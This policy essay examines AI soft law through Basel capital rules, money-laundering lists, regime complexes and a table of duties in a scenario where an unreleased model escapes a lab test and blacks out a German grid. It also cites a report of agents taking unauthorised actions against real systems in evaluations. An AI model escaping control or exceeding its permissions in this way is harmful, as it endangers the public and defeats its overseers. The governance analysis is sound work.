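Researchers have done more to count AI soft law programmes than to test them. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University found 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them between 2017 and 2019. They report in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that governments created more than a third. About 30%, or roughly 190, publicly mentioned a mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

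Even 30% is a generous figure. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the same survey, lists staff training, internal committees and the support of senior managers among the mechanisms that counted. Outside verification also counted, and would be far more likely than these measures to catch a company that broke its commitments. Most of the programmes also contained little that anyone could verify, as 79% were principles, recommendations or strategies. Only 12 of the 634 were voluntary moratoria or bans.

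The survey ended before the current generation of models appeared. In 2021, the two researchers predicted that soft law would dominate AI governance "for the foreseeable future" (quoted in *Regulatory Markets*, 2023), and for general-purpose models they have mostly been right. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. At the end of July 2026, only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost all the public bodies that test models had no power to act on the results.

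In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant borrows Churchill's remark about democracy to suggest that soft law may be the worst form of governance except for all the others. That is a fair defence where the alternative is no rule, but it is weaker where a legislature is able to act, as California's did.

### The Basel rules and the money-laundering lists

Soft law has its best record in finance. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from a dozen countries, agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the rule.

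Much of the pressure came from access to markets. Britain and the United States had agreed on a joint standard in early 1987 and could have applied it to foreign banks in London and New York. Japanese and European banks needed those markets, so their governments had good reason to accept a common rule that they could help write. Investors and rating agencies later treated a low capital ratio as a sign of weakness.

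The rules did not make banks safe, as the 2008 crisis showed. Governments also depart from them when compliance is expensive. In 2014 the Committee's assessors judged the EU's version "materially non-compliant", but the EU faced no penalty. Britain and the EU have since postponed parts of the newest standards, partly to see what the United States would do. Fear of falling behind a rival can therefore weaken even successful soft law.

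The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Officials from other countries evaluate each government's laws and how well they work. The Task Force puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" and the worst on a "black list". Banks elsewhere then check customers from those countries more closely, often because national law requires it, and some stop doing business there.

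Economists at the IMF estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Pakistan, which was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, passed more than a dozen laws to get off it.

The lists have changed laws more reliably than they have stopped crime. In 2022 the Task Force reported that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and rules, but many struggled to make them work. Powerful countries also face less pressure. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest possible grade on the transparency of company ownership, but the Task Force did not list it.

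A list of unsafe AI developers would have much less force by itself. A bank avoids a listed country because its own regulator may punish it and other banks may stop dealing with it. A company that buys a model from a careless developer usually faces neither threat, and much of the harm from an escaped agent would fall on other people. *Soft law 2.0* suggests making compliance a condition for insurance, grants or publication in leading journals. These conditions might influence a small company or a university, but the richest developers can do without these benefits.

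Critical infrastructure is a better place to try a list. Regulators already audit and fine grid companies, as they do banks. If grid standards barred operators from using AI from developers that refuse outside testing, those developers would lose sales. However, the market for control-room software is small, and the rule would not apply to models that developers keep for their own use.

A list would have far more power if being on it meant losing access to chips. But the United States controls much of the supply, and it would be as unlikely to cut off its own leading developers as the Task Force was to list the United States.

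### Many institutions, no single authority

AI governance is a regime complex, with a dozen or so forums and no body that has authority over them all. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced the term to describe the control of seeds and plant genes, which agreements on farming, biodiversity and patents all cover. Rules in a regime complex often conflict because the negotiators in one forum rarely coordinate closely with those in another.

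Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, take a more favourable view. They expect a single comprehensive regime only where the most powerful governments want roughly the same thing. Where interests diverge and knowledge is uncertain, several loosely connected institutions can be more flexible and adaptable. Some studies they cite found that the Montreal Protocol had reduced warming gases much more than the Kyoto Protocol on climate.

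In a lecture with the same title, Keohane (2010) said an ideal comprehensive regime would be better, but called regime complexes the best governments could do "under present political circumstances". A Harvard Belfer Center policy brief on the argument warns that scattered institutions can also produce chaos, gridlock and more opportunities for a veto.

Cihon and colleagues apply the analysis to AI and use the Montreal Protocol as a warning. The protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and the parties did not agree to phase these down until 2016. A central AI organisation could prevent such conflicts. It would also spare poorer countries the expense of sending experts to every forum.

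But a central organisation would take a long time to create, and its failure would do more damage. Cihon and colleagues note that tariff negotiations among 19 countries in 1947 took eight months, while a later round among 125 took 91 months. They conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, because governments might be stuck with it.

Governments can also choose the forum that suits them, which scholars call forum shopping. This sometimes helps. Supporters of a landmine ban, for example, got one by leaving the CCW. But it can also keep a subject off the agenda, as when the United States and Israel resisted detailed discussion of AI in the UN's cyber talks. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and warns that companies may also shop around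 for convenient regulators.

The best argument for having many institutions is that one may catch what another misses, but this works only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three institutions each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous incident. If the gaps in their rules are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 12.5%. If they would all miss it because their rules contain the same exemption, the chance is still 50%.

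The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both largely exempt research done before an AI system is released, and neither covers defence. Because they share these gaps, they back each other up much less than two separate instruments might be expected to.

### An AI agent that blacks out another country

Suppose that an unreleased model escapes from a test at a laboratory in California, gets into the control system of a German grid operator and cuts off power to a million people. These are the main rules that would apply or come close to applying:

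| Instrument | Whom it addresses | What it would require | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customary duty to prevent cross-border harm | United States | Reasonable care | No court has applied it to an AI agent |
| UN cyber norm (h) | All states, voluntarily | Help for Germany on request | A deadline; the norm also refers to "malicious" activity |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developer, if the Act covers the model | A first report within two days under the code | Coverage of tests before release |
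| Council of Europe convention | Nobody until it enters into force | Exchange of information between governments | A duty on companies to inform their government |
| California's frontier AI law | Developer | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A warning to Germany; loss of control generally counts only if it kills or injures someone |
| EU grid and cybersecurity rules | German grid operator | Secure systems and an early warning within 24 hours | Any duty on the developer |
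| Paris Call | Developer, if it signed | The ability to stop models within its control | Legal force, and a duty to warn anyone |

France, as a victim of the attack, could have a clearer duty to warn other countries than the United States, where the laboratory is based. If the blackout in Germany caused a reactor accident in France, the 1986 nuclear convention would oblige France to warn its neighbours "forthwith". No treaty in force clearly obliges the United States to warn France or Germany about the agent. Germany's government would soon learn that its grid was under attack, but it might have to work out for itself where the attack came from.

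Several duties would fill most of the gap:

- The developer tells its own government as soon as an agent escapes, even if nobody has suffered harm yet.
- That government warns the countries at risk within a fixed number of hours, through contacts named in advance.
- The developer does everything it can to stop the agent and keeps the records of what it did.
- Independent investigators get access to those records.
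- Governments agree beforehand on who pays for the damage.

The duty to report harmless escapes may be the most useful, because it could expose a weakness before anyone loses power. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison that found no duty to report near misses in either the Californian or the EU rules. There would be many events to report, since they note that in ten evaluation runs Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

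### Does soft law lead to binding law or delay it?

Supporters of soft law often present it as the first stage of binding law. Pasqua traces the AI Act's rules on transparency and accountability to an EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines. The Council of Europe's negotiators also drew on preparatory studies and public consultations. Earlier cases also fit this pattern, including the IAEA principles behind the Convention on Nuclear Safety and the company promises that resemble California's law.

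However, although binding rules can usually be traced back to a guideline, the share of guidelines that become binding appears to be small. Even if 20 of the 634 programmes in the Arizona survey had become law, that would be only about 3%.

In most cases where soft texts became binding, a legislature or regulator had authority over those who would have to pay for compliance. Often a disaster gave it the motive to act, as the 2003 blackout did for the grid standards. The UN's cyber norms are as voluntary as they were in 2015, and no legislature has authority over the governments that accepted them. Lawmakers have also adopted definitions and reporting duties from soft texts more readily than expensive limits. California's law, for example, sets no level of risk at which developers must stop.

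Critics argue the opposite, that soft law delays binding rules by making action seem less urgent. The best evidence for this is the roughly 12-year gap between the federal advice on protecting Texas power plants against cold and the first mandatory standards. Industry sometimes intends the delay from the start. *Soft law 2.0* cites the video game rating system, which publishers created to avoid government regulation.

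The claim is less convincing for agreements between states, because a voluntary text can delay a binding rule only if somebody was in a position to make one. Governments had already failed to agree on Switzerland's nuclear amendment when they adopted the Vienna Declaration, so the Declaration did not displace a treaty they could have agreed on. The United States or Russia could have blocked a protocol on autonomous weapons whether or not the CCW had adopted its guiding principles.

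Both effects are therefore likely to be strongest inside countries and the EU, where lawmakers can turn a guideline into law or use it as an excuse to wait. A fixed deadline makes waiting harder. After FERC set a deadline for the data-centre standards, the first drafts passed their final industry ballot within about three months.
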